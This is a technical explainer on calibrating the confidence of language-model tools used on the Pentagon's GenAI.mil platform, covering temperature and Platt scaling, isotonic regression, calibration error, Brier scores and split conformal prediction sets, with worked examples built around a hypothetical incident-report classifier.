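# Post-hoc recalibration, conformal prediction and abstention for defense language-model tools

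## Defense language-model tools and what their confidence means

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by how probable it is given the text so far. Its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, and when a user asks how sure it is, the confidence it states is often too high. Engineers have three main ways to address this after training. Post-hoc recalibration adjusts the model's confidence to match how often it has been right. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate, under stated assumptions. Abstention withholds an answer that is too likely to be wrong, usually so that a person can answer instead. All three leave the model unchanged, which suits an organization that buys its models from someone else.

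In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a web platform that gives its workforce access to commercial models, starting with a version of Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government. According to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026), the new models are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. A dispute over contractual limits on use kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform.

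The number of people who use GenAI.mil is slightly unclear. On September 22 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The figures can't both be current if they count the same people. Mazol's may have been old, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) had already reported 1.7 million three weeks earlier in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*.

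Much of the work is paperwork, including personnel matters, logistics, contracting, and market research for equipment buyers. In June, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2026) moved its search tool for more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto the platform. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that one official told a short-staffed team to use GenAI.mil for a report it owed Congress, and that about a week later the team called the result its best in years. This is a judgment about the writing and does not include an error rate.

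NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reports that the August announcement does not specify whether staff may use ChatGPT Mil for intelligence analysis or operational planning. Mazol said, however, that the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. So far, nearly all the public evidence on how well such models' confidence matches their accuracy comes from general benchmarks of trivia, school mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

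### Where a confidence score comes from

A confidence score is a number that accompanies an answer and should track how likely the answer is to be right. There are several ways to get one, and they can give different scores for the same answer.

One way to measure confidence is to read the probabilities the model computes as it writes. Suppose it answers "fuel line leak" in three fragments, or tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get small products even when they are correct, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, use the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. When the possible answers form a short list, the model's probabilities for the listed labels, rescaled to sum to one, can serve as the scores. Free text is harder to score because "fuel line leak" and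 "leaking fuel line" are the same answer, but each wording gets only part of the probability. Commercial vendors also often withhold these probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*.

A tool can estimate confidence from agreement among repeated samples, without access to the model's internals. It sends the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and if seven replies name the same cause, the score is 0.7. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang et al., 2026) compared 21 methods of estimating uncertainty across five models, on trivia, grade-school mathematics and programming. Two methods that measure how far sampled answers agree did best overall, but the ranking of methods varied with the task, so the result is little more than a reason to try agreement first on defense queries. Sampling multiplies the computation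 needed, and a model that makes the same mistake all ten times still gets a score of 1.0. Asking different models might catch some of those mistakes. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, mentions that GenAI.mil users can now get "a first, second and third opinion", though three models trained on similar text may well share an error.

The simplest method, which works with any model, is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. For models tuned on human feedback, this number can track accuracy better than the raw token probabilities, which the tuning may distort, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). But the number changes with the wording of the prompt, and prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence. The number may also reflect "learned rhetoric rather than internal uncertainty" (*An Analysis of Training-Free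 Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026).

A team that tests one of these signals can't assume the result holds for another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) stresses that a model's token probabilities may track its accuracy well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse. Even a single signal can vary widely with the prompt. Kim and Kang took five open models and four question sets, held each answer fixed, and changed only the text in front of it when they read its token probability. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had actually produced the answer. The ranking of the answers also changed, and the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one rose from 0.568 to 0.757, where 0.5 is a coin toss. These were mostly small models answering general-knowledge questions, but the lesson carries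 over to defense tools. A confidence test applies only to the model, prompt and way of reading the score that it used.

### Calibration and its measurement

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed share of correct answers. If a tool has perfect calibration, then of all the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are right, and the same holds at every other level:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

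A single answer can't confirm or refute a tool's stated confidence. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence may be one of the 10% expected to be wrong, so a tester has to collect many answers and compare them in groups.

Testers usually plot calibration in a reliability diagram. They sort answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten of equal width, and plot each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis against its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Points fall on the diagonal when a model is perfectly calibrated and below it when the model is overconfident. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that take actions as well as answer questions, and all three prompt-based methods produced points well below the diagonal. Their scores still helped to rank attempts by likelihood of success, but the paper concludes that nobody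 should read them as probabilities without recalibrating them first.

Expected calibration error boils the diagram down to one number. It takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps in proportion to how many answers each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b \rvert$$

In a hypothetical example, a tool gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%. Of the answers at 90%, 75 are right, a gap of 0.15. Of those at 60%, 55 are right, a gap of 0.05. Each group is half the total, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10, which means that stated confidence differs from the share of correct answers by ten percentage points on average.

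Calibration error ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so overconfidence in one group of answers doesn't cancel underconfidence in another. If 75 of the answers given 60% confidence had been right, the tool would have been overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other by the same amount. Average confidence and overall accuracy would both have been 75%, which looks perfect, but the calibration error would have been 0.15.

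A tool can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. In the original example, 130 of the 200 answers are right. A tool that put 65% on every one of them would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't help an analyst decide which to check. Many evaluations therefore add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The example scores 0.230 and the uniform 65% scores 0.228, so the overconfident tool does marginally worse on this measure than one that gives every answer the same confidence. Relabeling the 90% answers as 75% and the 60% answers as 55%, a crude form of post-hoc recalibration, lowers the example's Brier score to 0.218 without changing any answer.

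ffrench-Constant and colleagues used the Brier score to test the stated confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four options and honestly reporting 25% would earn 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. Five of the 15 did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among the newest of Google's models in the test, came last at 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The questions were deliberately odd (one category asked for facts that no one could know without having been there), so the scores don't transfer to defense documents. But they do make it hard to assume that a newer or more accurate model comes with trustworthy confidence.

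To correct a tool's confidence, a team needs a calibration set of labeled examples, held out from training, to compare the tool's scores with the truth. For a defense tool, these would typically be past queries for which analysts have established the right answer. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that one common correction method was often effective when fitted on as few as 50 examples, on mathematics questions whose answers are easy to grade. Checking that the correction worked takes more examples. If a tool's true success rate at some confidence level is 75%, a sample of 100 answers at that level will usually contain between 67 and 83 correct ones. Splitting 50 examples across ten confidence bins leaves only about five in each.

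The calibration set must also resemble the queries the tool will receive, and a difference between them, known as distribution shift, can undo the correction. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* cautions that an update to a commercial model may change its calibration along with its answers. On a platform with three vendors' models, each model needs its own results on the calibration set, and each new version needs a fresh check.

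### From a score to an answer

A hypothetical tool that receives 1,000 queries a day at a military headquarters illustrates the order of the steps. In some queries, users ask it to sort an incident report into one of six event types: equipment failure, fire, injury, theft or loss, cyber intrusion, or drone sighting. In others, they ask free-text questions about the reports, such as which unit was involved or what caused the damage.

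Suppose a report describes smoke from a generator and a burned cable. The model labels it "fire" with a score of 0.90. On the calibration set, answers with that score were right 75% of the time, so the tool lowers the score to 0.75. This is below the threshold of 0.80, so the tool withholds its answer and passes the report to an analyst. Without the correction, the tool would have entered "fire" in the record without review.

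The rule could instead use conformal prediction to produce a set of possible answers, such as "fire or equipment failure". In a simple design, the tool would give its answer if the set had one member and send a longer set to the analyst as a shortlist. Conformal methods can work from raw scores, so the correction is optional. Whether or not the rule produces a set, either the tool or a person gives the final answer.

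The literature on these rules uses "coverage" for two quantities. In conformal prediction, coverage, more clearly called set coverage, is the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer. If the tool returns sets for 100 reports and 90 include the true event type, its set coverage is 90%. In selective prediction, the study of models that may decline to answer, coverage is the answer rate, the share of queries that the tool answers itself rather than passing on. If it answers 700 of its 1,000 daily queries, its answer rate is 70%.

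Set coverage and answer rate can vary independently. A tool that always listed all six event types would have 100% set coverage but be useless, and one that answered every query would have a 100% answer rate however often it was wrong. A contractor's promise of "95% coverage" therefore means very little until the contractor specifies which kind.

Abstention means withholding an answer because it is too likely to be wrong, and deferral means passing that query to a human analyst. A model can also refuse on policy grounds, for reasons unrelated to doubt. In the ConfidenceBench test, most refusals were on questions asking for a particular word from a well-known book, and the majority of those refusals concerned copyright. The test scored each refusal as a random guess at 25% confidence, which is reasonable for a benchmark but does not show whether the model could have produced the word.

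The headquarters tool could have this problem whenever a report mentions explosives. An analyst asks how a device worked, and the model declines under its vendor's safety rules. If the log records the refusal as an abstention, the answer rate drops, and the team may lower its confidence threshold to raise the rate again. The model would still refuse those questions, but more doubtful answers to other questions would get through.

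## Temperature scaling and other corrections to confidence

In the headquarters example, the tool lowered the score on its "fire" label from 0.90 to 0.75 before it decided whether to answer. The usual way to make this correction is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, the temperature. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularized the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They found that newer image classifiers were more accurate than older ones but also more overconfident, and that temperature scaling removed much of the overconfidence on most of their datasets.

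### How temperature scaling works

Before a model reports probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each option. The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Temperature scaling divides every raw score $z_k$ by T first:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the raw scores are 4 for fire, 2 for equipment failure and 1 for theft. At T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, so fire's probability is 54.6/64.7, or 0.84. At T = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and fire's probability falls to 0.63. As T grows, the three probabilities approach one third each, and as T shrinks toward zero, the top one approaches 1. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which score is largest, so fire leads at every temperature, and the tool's answers, and therefore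 its accuracy, don't change.

The team finds T with the calibration set. For each labeled example, it takes the probability that the rescaled model gives to the true option $y_i$, and then the negative logarithm of that probability. The average of these values is the negative log-likelihood, and the best T makes it as small as possible:

$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q_{i,y_i}(T)$$

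Confident mistakes dominate the average log loss. The loss is 4.6 when a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.01, compared with 0.7 when it gives 0.5. Minimizing the average therefore gives an overconfident model a temperature above 1.

Many tools have only one number per answer, such as a stated confidence *s*. The team can then treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options, convert *s* to log-odds, divide by T and convert back:

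$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{s}{1-s}}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

At T = 2, this takes the square root of the odds. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, which become about 4.4 to 1, or a confidence of 0.81. A confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a confidence of 0.75, as in the headquarters example.

The 200 answers used earlier to explain calibration error also illustrate how a temperature is fitted. Of the 100 answers at 90%, 75 were right, and of the 100 at 60%, 55 were right. The average loss is 0.674 at T = 1, 0.625 at T = 2 and 0.641 at T = 4, and the minimum is almost exactly at 2. That temperature turns 90% into 75% and 60% into 55%, the same relabeling that improved the Brier score. With real data, a single temperature usually can't match every group of answers at once.

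The temperature is easy to fit. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that the loss is a convex function of 1/T, so any standard optimizer will find the minimum. But if the calibration set contains no wrong answers, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the "corrected" tool reports 100% confidence in everything. This can happen by chance when the set is small. A tool that is right 95% of the time will get 50 out of 50 about once in 13 tries. One remedy is to forbid temperatures below 1. Mattei and Loureiro also show that using the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the raw scores gives the same result, which helps when a vendor returns probabilities for the labels but not the scores.

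In the 2017 tests, calibration error fell most on images. For one network that sorted pictures into 100 categories, it fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. It fell less on text, from 8.0% to 4.1% for news articles in 20 categories, and rose very slightly for Reuters articles, where it was already below 1%. Sorting incident reports is more like sorting news articles than sorting photographs, although the text tests used small classifiers, not language models.

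### Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression

When a tool has only a single score per answer, temperature scaling can't move that score across 50%. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of zero, and zero divided by any temperature is still zero, so scores above 50% stay above it. No temperature can therefore calibrate a model whose scores are always above 50% but whose answers are usually wrong.

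Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, often ran into this limit. The study collected stated confidence from 11 small open models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and used 200 labels for each fit. In 8 of the 22 pairings of model and question set, the fitted temperature reached the top of the search range, 100. The smallest Gemma 3 model got 25.5% of grade-school science questions right, and temperature scaling lowered its calibration error from 0.687 to 0.262. That is close to the lowest possible error, 0.245, because every score was above 0.5 and accuracy was 0.255.

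Platt scaling gets past one half by adding a constant:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

Setting *a* = 1/T and *b* = 0 gives temperature scaling. A negative *b* lowers every score, including those near 50%, and reduced the same Gemma model's calibration error to 0.030. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) also includes beta calibration, which puts separate weights on log *s* and log(1 − *s*), so it can adjust high scores more than low ones.

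Histogram binning groups the calibration answers by score and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. It doesn't assume a curve, but it requires estimating more numbers. With 200 labels and ten equally full bins, each bin holds only 20 answers, so the estimates for neighboring bins can easily end up in the wrong order.

Isotonic regression prevents that reversal by requiring that the corrected confidence never fall as the raw score rises. The procedure sorts the answers by score. When a higher-scoring group was right less often than the group below it, the procedure merges the two and gives both their joint average, repeating until no such pair remains. This produces a step function with as many steps as the data support. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression had a lower calibration error than Platt scaling in 12 of the 22 pairings. But it also reduced the average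 number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, and left only one in the worst cases. Five levels leave very few places to put a threshold, and a tool with only one level must answer everything or nothing.

| Method | Numbers to fit | Labels it needs | Effect on the order of single scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Few | Keeps it |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Few | Keeps it if *a* is positive |
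| Histogram binning | One per bin | Enough to fill every bin | Creates ties and can reverse bins |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | Many, across the whole range of scores | Creates ties but no reversals |

When the model has raw scores for several options, a team can fit a full matrix of weights instead of a single temperature. This means fitting 42 numbers for the six event types, but 10,100 for 100 image categories. In the 100-category case, matrix scaling raised calibration error on the network mentioned above from 16.5% to 25.5% because it overfitted the calibration set. Guo and colleagues took this as evidence that overconfidence is a simple problem that simple corrections handle best.

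Another reason to prefer the single number is that temperature scaling never changes the model's top answer. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other correction linear in the raw scores has this property. A matrix can change the top answer, for instance by turning some "fire" labels into "equipment failure". That might be an improvement if the model overuses "fire", but the team would then have to retest the tool's accuracy as well as its confidence.

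### Tokens, whole answers and tasks

Language models are often fairly well calibrated after pretraining on large amounts of text. Later training with rewards tends to undo this because it concentrates probability on the replies with the highest rewards. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick experiment in which using a temperature of 2.5 for every task largely repaired calibration on several tasks for a model trained on human feedback. According to the paper, heavier training of this kind might do damage that no temperature can fix.

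Applying temperature scaling to each token separately does not reliably calibrate a model's confidence in its claims, which most defense users care about more than its next-token probabilities. A model can be well calibrated about how often "leak" follows "fuel line" and still be overconfident about whether a fuel line leak caused the damage.

Mattei and Loureiro use a toy model that writes two digits to show that token-by-token temperature scaling can have the opposite of its expected effect. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second digit is close to a coin toss, and after a 0, it is almost always 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the output slightly more predictable rather than less, because more outputs begin with 0 and the second digit is then nearly certain. Computing the temperature-scaled probability of a whole text would avoid this, but would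 require a sum over every text the model could write.

A simpler approach is to give each whole answer one score, have analysts mark past answers right or wrong, and fit the single-score formula to those marks. The score can be the model's stated confidence, the agreement among sampled answers, or the probability of "Yes" when the model is shown its own answer and asked to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it is correct.

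The fitted temperature is different from the "temperature" setting that many vendors offer, which controls how random the model's writing is. Changing that setting doesn't by itself calibrate the tool's confidence. But if a tool measures confidence by agreement among ten sampled answers, changing the setting will shift the scores, and the team will have to fit the correction again.

Tasks differ in how much correction they need. In Shen's study, the best temperature for one Qwen model was 0.97 on science questions and 8.94 on questions built around common misconceptions. A single temperature for both would have fit at least one of them badly. In 2024, two groups tried to predict the right temperature from the input.

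Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small network to predict one temperature for a whole task from the language model's internal representation of a set of unlabeled questions. They tested it on 57 exam subjects with a Llama 2 chat model, each time leaving the tested subject out of training. Average calibration error fell from 0.260 to 0.078, compared with 0.119 for a temperature fitted on the other subjects and 0.062 for one fitted with the tested subject's own labels. The network did better than ordinary fitting only when fewer than about 30 labels were available. *SupportCal* (2026) proposes another way to calibrate without labels.

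Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predicted a separate temperature for every token. They trained the predictor on general instructions and answers, pushing it toward an even spread of probability wherever the model was wrong. On the same exam benchmark and the same Llama 2 model, their method cut calibration error from 0.298 to 0.125, while a single temperature cut it to 0.270. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because the single temperature was also fitted to the general instructions and not to exam questions. Finer adjustment isn't always better, since one temperature per task did slightly better than one per question in the Thermometer tests.

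Both methods need access to the model's internal state, as do methods that retrain the model, and a buyer of a closed commercial model doesn't have that access. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the correction into training as two nested problems. The inner problem trains the model to answer correctly, with an adjustable scale and shift for each token in its vocabulary. The outer problem sets those scales and shifts to make the model's predictions on held-out questions as spread out as possible, which counteracts overconfidence.

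One comparison of ordinary temperature scaling with the nested method used four open models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the fitting data were general instructions and the test was a set of multiple-choice exams, ordinary temperature scaling raised the calibration error of a version of Llama 3.1 from 0.178 to 0.251. The nested method lowered it to 0.105, but accuracy fell by about two points. On a Mistral model, accuracy fell by eight points. When the fitting data came from the same exams as the test, Llama's calibration error was 0.022 with ordinary temperature scaling and 0.175 with the nested method. A team that can label a few hundred of its own queries therefore has little reason to retrain a model just to improve its confidence scores, at least while those queries stay the same.

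### Errors that cancel out

Even with the right data, a correction that uses only the score treats all queries with the same score alike. Suppose the headquarters tool gives a confidence of 0.75 to 100 reports of equipment failure and 100 of cyber intrusion, and gets 90 of the first group right and 60 of the second. It is underconfident about equipment failures and overconfident about intrusions. But overall it gets 150 of 200 right, which is exactly 75%, so the reliability diagram shows a point on the diagonal and temperature scaling leaves all 200 scores unchanged.

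A team that suspects calibration differs by event type can fit a separate correction for each type, though each correction then gets only a fraction of the labels. This is harder when nobody knows which queries to separate. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained a network to place questions close together when the model's confidence was off in the same direction. They then averaged outcome minus confidence among neighboring questions. A negative average means the model is overconfident in that region.

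The evaluation covered 12 models and four benchmarks, or 48 pairings. In 18 of them, calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression both reduced the overall error, but they often made confidence less accurate on questions where it had been accurate. A correction based on the neighborhoods helped in the overconfident and underconfident regions and left the others about the same.

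The study used models that had not yet had chat training and covered only answers that are plainly right or wrong, so the exact figures may not carry over to a tool on GenAI.mil. The method also needs enough labels to fill each neighborhood. Still, before trusting a single temperature, a team can with little effort compare confidence with accuracy separately for each event type, reporting unit or document source.

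### The order of queries

A tool that withholds its less certain answers works well mainly if wrong answers score lower than right ones. Rescaling a single score can't change which answers score lower. If one query has a higher score than another, it also has higher log-odds. Dividing both log-odds by the same positive T preserves their order, and so does converting them back to scores. The same holds for Platt scaling with a positive *a*.

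Every threshold on the corrected scores therefore has an exact equivalent on the raw ones. At T = 2, the headquarters tool's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a raw score of 0.941. The team could skip the correction, set the threshold at 0.941 and get the same decision on every report. But the correction lets people interpret the threshold. If the fit is good, a threshold of 0.80 means that the least certain answers the tool gives are right about 80% of the time.

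*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme case in which one model's stated confidence on medical exam questions needed a temperature of about 47.9. Scaling compressed the scores from a range of 0.5–1.0 to 0.50–0.62. This removed the overconfidence but did not change the questions' ranking by confidence, so the error rate at any given answer rate stayed the same.

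In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) found the same split between calibration and error detection on a task somewhat closer to analysis. They asked 12 open models whether one thing directly causes another, using six published causal diagrams as the answer key. For example, if exposure to a virus causes infection and infection causes a positive test, then exposure causes the positive test only indirectly, so the right answer is "No". The models answered "Yes" for 40% of indirect links, often with high confidence.

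For two of the models, the researchers saved the raw scores for "Yes" and "No" and rescaled them. As the temperature rose, calibration error and the Brier score both fell for Gemma 4 31B and changed less for Qwen2.5-72B. For both models, rescaling corrected no wrong labels and barely changed the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. Switching to another confidence signal looked more promising. Among the five larger models, that chance averaged 0.58 when confidence came from raw scores and 0.77 when it came from agreement across five prompts, though with only six diagrams the differences between signals were not statistically significant.

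Temperature scaling can change how reports rank by confidence, but only when a tool chooses among three or more options and rescales the whole list. Suppose one report has raw scores (4, 2, 1) and another has (2.5, 0.9, −10). At T = 1 their top probabilities are 0.844 and 0.832, so the first report ranks higher. At T = 2 they are 0.629 and 0.689, so the second ranks higher. The order switches at a temperature of about 1.15.

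The two reports can switch order because they have different numbers of plausible alternatives. The first has a comfortable lead over two. The second has a narrower lead over one, and its third option is practically impossible. A higher temperature gives more weight to every plausible alternative, so it lowers the top probability more for the first report. The order can't change when there are only two options, because the top probability then depends on a single gap. A team that uses the full list of label scores should therefore check again, after fitting T, how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The new order may be better or worse, since fitting T doesn't optimize the order.

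Temperatures that vary by input can also reorder queries, even when each query has only one score. If a tool divides the log-odds by 3 for cyber reports and by 1 for equipment reports, a cyber label at 0.90 drops to 0.68 and falls behind an equipment label at 0.80. This can improve the ranking, because the type of report is information that the score alone lacks. A single temperature adds no such information. Fitting one can show that about a quarter of the "fire" labels with a raw score of 0.90 are wrong, but not whether the label for the burned generator cable is one of them.

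The fitted temperature also does not guarantee any error rate, because it is an estimate from a limited sample. If the team in the 200-answer example drew another 200 answers from the same source, its new temperature would usually fall between 1.4 and 3.4. A raw score of 0.90 would then become a corrected score between 0.66 and 0.82. In about one draw in ten, the corrected score would exceed the 0.80 threshold, and the tool would enter "fire" in the record without review.

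## Conformal prediction sets when the possible answers can be listed

Unlike temperature scaling, conformal prediction comes with a guarantee, but it sometimes returns several answers. The team picks an error rate α, such as 10%, and the method returns sets that contain the correct answer at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed the idea from the late 1990s onward. The method is simplest when the team can list every possible answer in advance, as with the six event types in the headquarters example.

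### Split conformal prediction step by step

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration set separate from the data that trained the model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, reduce it to a few steps:

1. Choose a disagreement score $s(x, y)$ that is high when the answer *y* looks wrong for the query *x*. The simplest is one minus the probability the model gives to *y*.
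2. Compute the score of the correct answer for each of the *n* calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold, $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new query, score every possible answer and keep those at or below the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x, y) \le \hat{q} \,\}$$

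Suppose the headquarters team has 499 past reports whose event types analysts have confirmed, and it sets α to 0.1. The threshold is then the 450th smallest score, because (499 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 450. If that score is 0.95, the tool keeps every event type to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.05. For the report of smoke from a generator, the model gives 0.90 to fire, 0.07 to equipment failure and 0.03 to the other four types together, so the set is "fire or equipment failure".

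A threshold of 0.95 is very lenient, because the model is overconfident. On 49 of the 499 calibration reports, the correct type scored above the threshold, meaning the model had given it a probability below 5%. A model that was less confident when wrong would get a stricter threshold and smaller sets.

The team has to fix the score before it looks at the calibration set. If it applies temperature scaling first, it should fit the temperature on other labeled reports. The guarantee then holds at any temperature, but the sets may change because rescaling a list of six options can change how reports rank.

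The list of answers must also be complete. If a report fits none of the six types, no prediction set can contain the correct answer, and removing such reports from the calibration data will make the tool look better than it is.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration examples and the new query could have arrived in any order with equal probability. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) define it formally. Random variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_m$ are exchangeable if, for every reordering σ of their indices,

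$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_m) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(m)})$$

where the symbol in the middle means "has the same joint distribution as". Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this condition. So do draws without replacement from a fixed archive, even though they are not independent. If the team shuffles an archive of 500 reports and uses the first 499 for calibration, the last one is exchangeable with the rest. Next month's reports may not be, if a new exercise or a new kind of drone has changed what units write about.

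For the proof, let $s_1, \dots, s_n$ be the calibration scores and $s_{n+1}$ the score of the new report's true event type. The tool can't compute $s_{n+1}$ because the true type is unknown, but the score still exists. The prediction set contains the true type exactly when $s_{n+1} \le \hat{q}$.

The same fixed formula produces all *n* + 1 scores, so if the reports are exchangeable, the scores are too. Assume for now that no two are equal. If someone sorted all of them, the new score would be equally likely to land in any of the *n* + 1 positions. It is at or below the *k*-th smallest calibration score exactly when it lands in position *k* or lower, so

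$$P\big(y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

For the headquarters tool this is 450/500, or exactly 90%. Rounding up can raise the figure above the target, but by less than 1/(*n* + 1).

The "+1" accounts for the new report. With ten calibration examples, the new score can land in any of 11 positions, so using the ninth smallest score as the threshold gives coverage of 9/11, or 82%, instead of the intended 90%. The formula picks the tenth score, which gives 91%. With only eight examples, the formula requires a ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the tool has to return every event type every time. Ties between scores can only raise coverage. They are common when the score comes from a stated confidence, because models tend to output round numbers.

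The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. If the model's scores were random, the sets would still reach 90% coverage by including an average of 5.4 of the six event types. A buyer therefore needs to know how large the sets are as well as how often they contain the correct event type.

### How much one calibration set can mislead

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the team might have drawn, but the team has only one. If its 499 reports happened to be easy, the threshold will be too strict for as long as the tool uses it. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of the coverage that a single calibration set produces, and *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) derives the same result:

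$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k)$$

With *n* = 499 and *k* = 450, this distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. For about 19 calibration sets in 20, the true coverage will be between roughly 87% and 93%. The spread shrinks slowly as the calibration set grows:

| Calibration examples | Position of the threshold | Standard deviation of set coverage |
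|---|---|---|
| 49 | 45th | 4.2 points |
| 99 | 90th | 3.0 points |
| 499 | 450th | 1.3 points |
| 999 | 900th | 0.9 points |

Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, whereas about 50 can be enough to fit a temperature.

Almost half of all calibration sets of 499 reports will give a true coverage below 90%. A team that has to promise 90% can reduce this risk by using a later score as the threshold. Using the 461st score instead of the 450th lowers the risk to about 4%, but makes the prediction sets somewhat larger.

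Checking the result adds more noise. If the team sets its threshold on 499 reports and measures coverage on another 500, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points. A result of 87% is then low but not alarming, while 80% would mean that the code is wrong or that the new reports differ from the first 499.

### Three disagreement scores

The score in the first step, one minus the probability of the answer, is called LAC, after *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016). If the model's probabilities are right, no other score gives smaller sets on average at the same coverage. But LAC tends to cover easy queries too often and hard ones too rarely.

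Suppose the team switches to a better model, for which LAC keeps every event type with a probability of at least 0.20. For a garbled report, the model assigns 0.32 to fire and 0.18, 0.16, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.09 to the other five types. The set contains only fire, even though the model assigns a total probability of 0.68 to the other types. The generator report, with 0.90 on fire, gets the same set.

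Adaptive prediction sets, or APS, use the whole list of probabilities. The score of an answer is the total probability of that answer and every answer at least as probable:

$$s_{\text{APS}}(x, y) = \sum_{y' :\, p(y') \ge p(y)} p(y')$$

For the garbled report, the running totals are 0.32, 0.50, 0.66, 0.80, 0.91 and 1.00. If the APS threshold is 0.95, the set contains the first five answers. For the generator report, the running totals are 0.90 for fire and 0.97 for equipment failure, so the set contains only fire. An analyst can now see from the size of the set which report is hard.

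In this plain form, APS can return an empty set for a very clear report. If the model gives fire a probability of 0.99, fire's score is 0.99, which is over the threshold, so fire is left out along with every lower-ranked answer. Some programmers put the top answer back into an empty set, which can only raise coverage. Others count only a random fraction *u* of the answer's own probability, in both calibration and use, which usually lowers the top answer's score.

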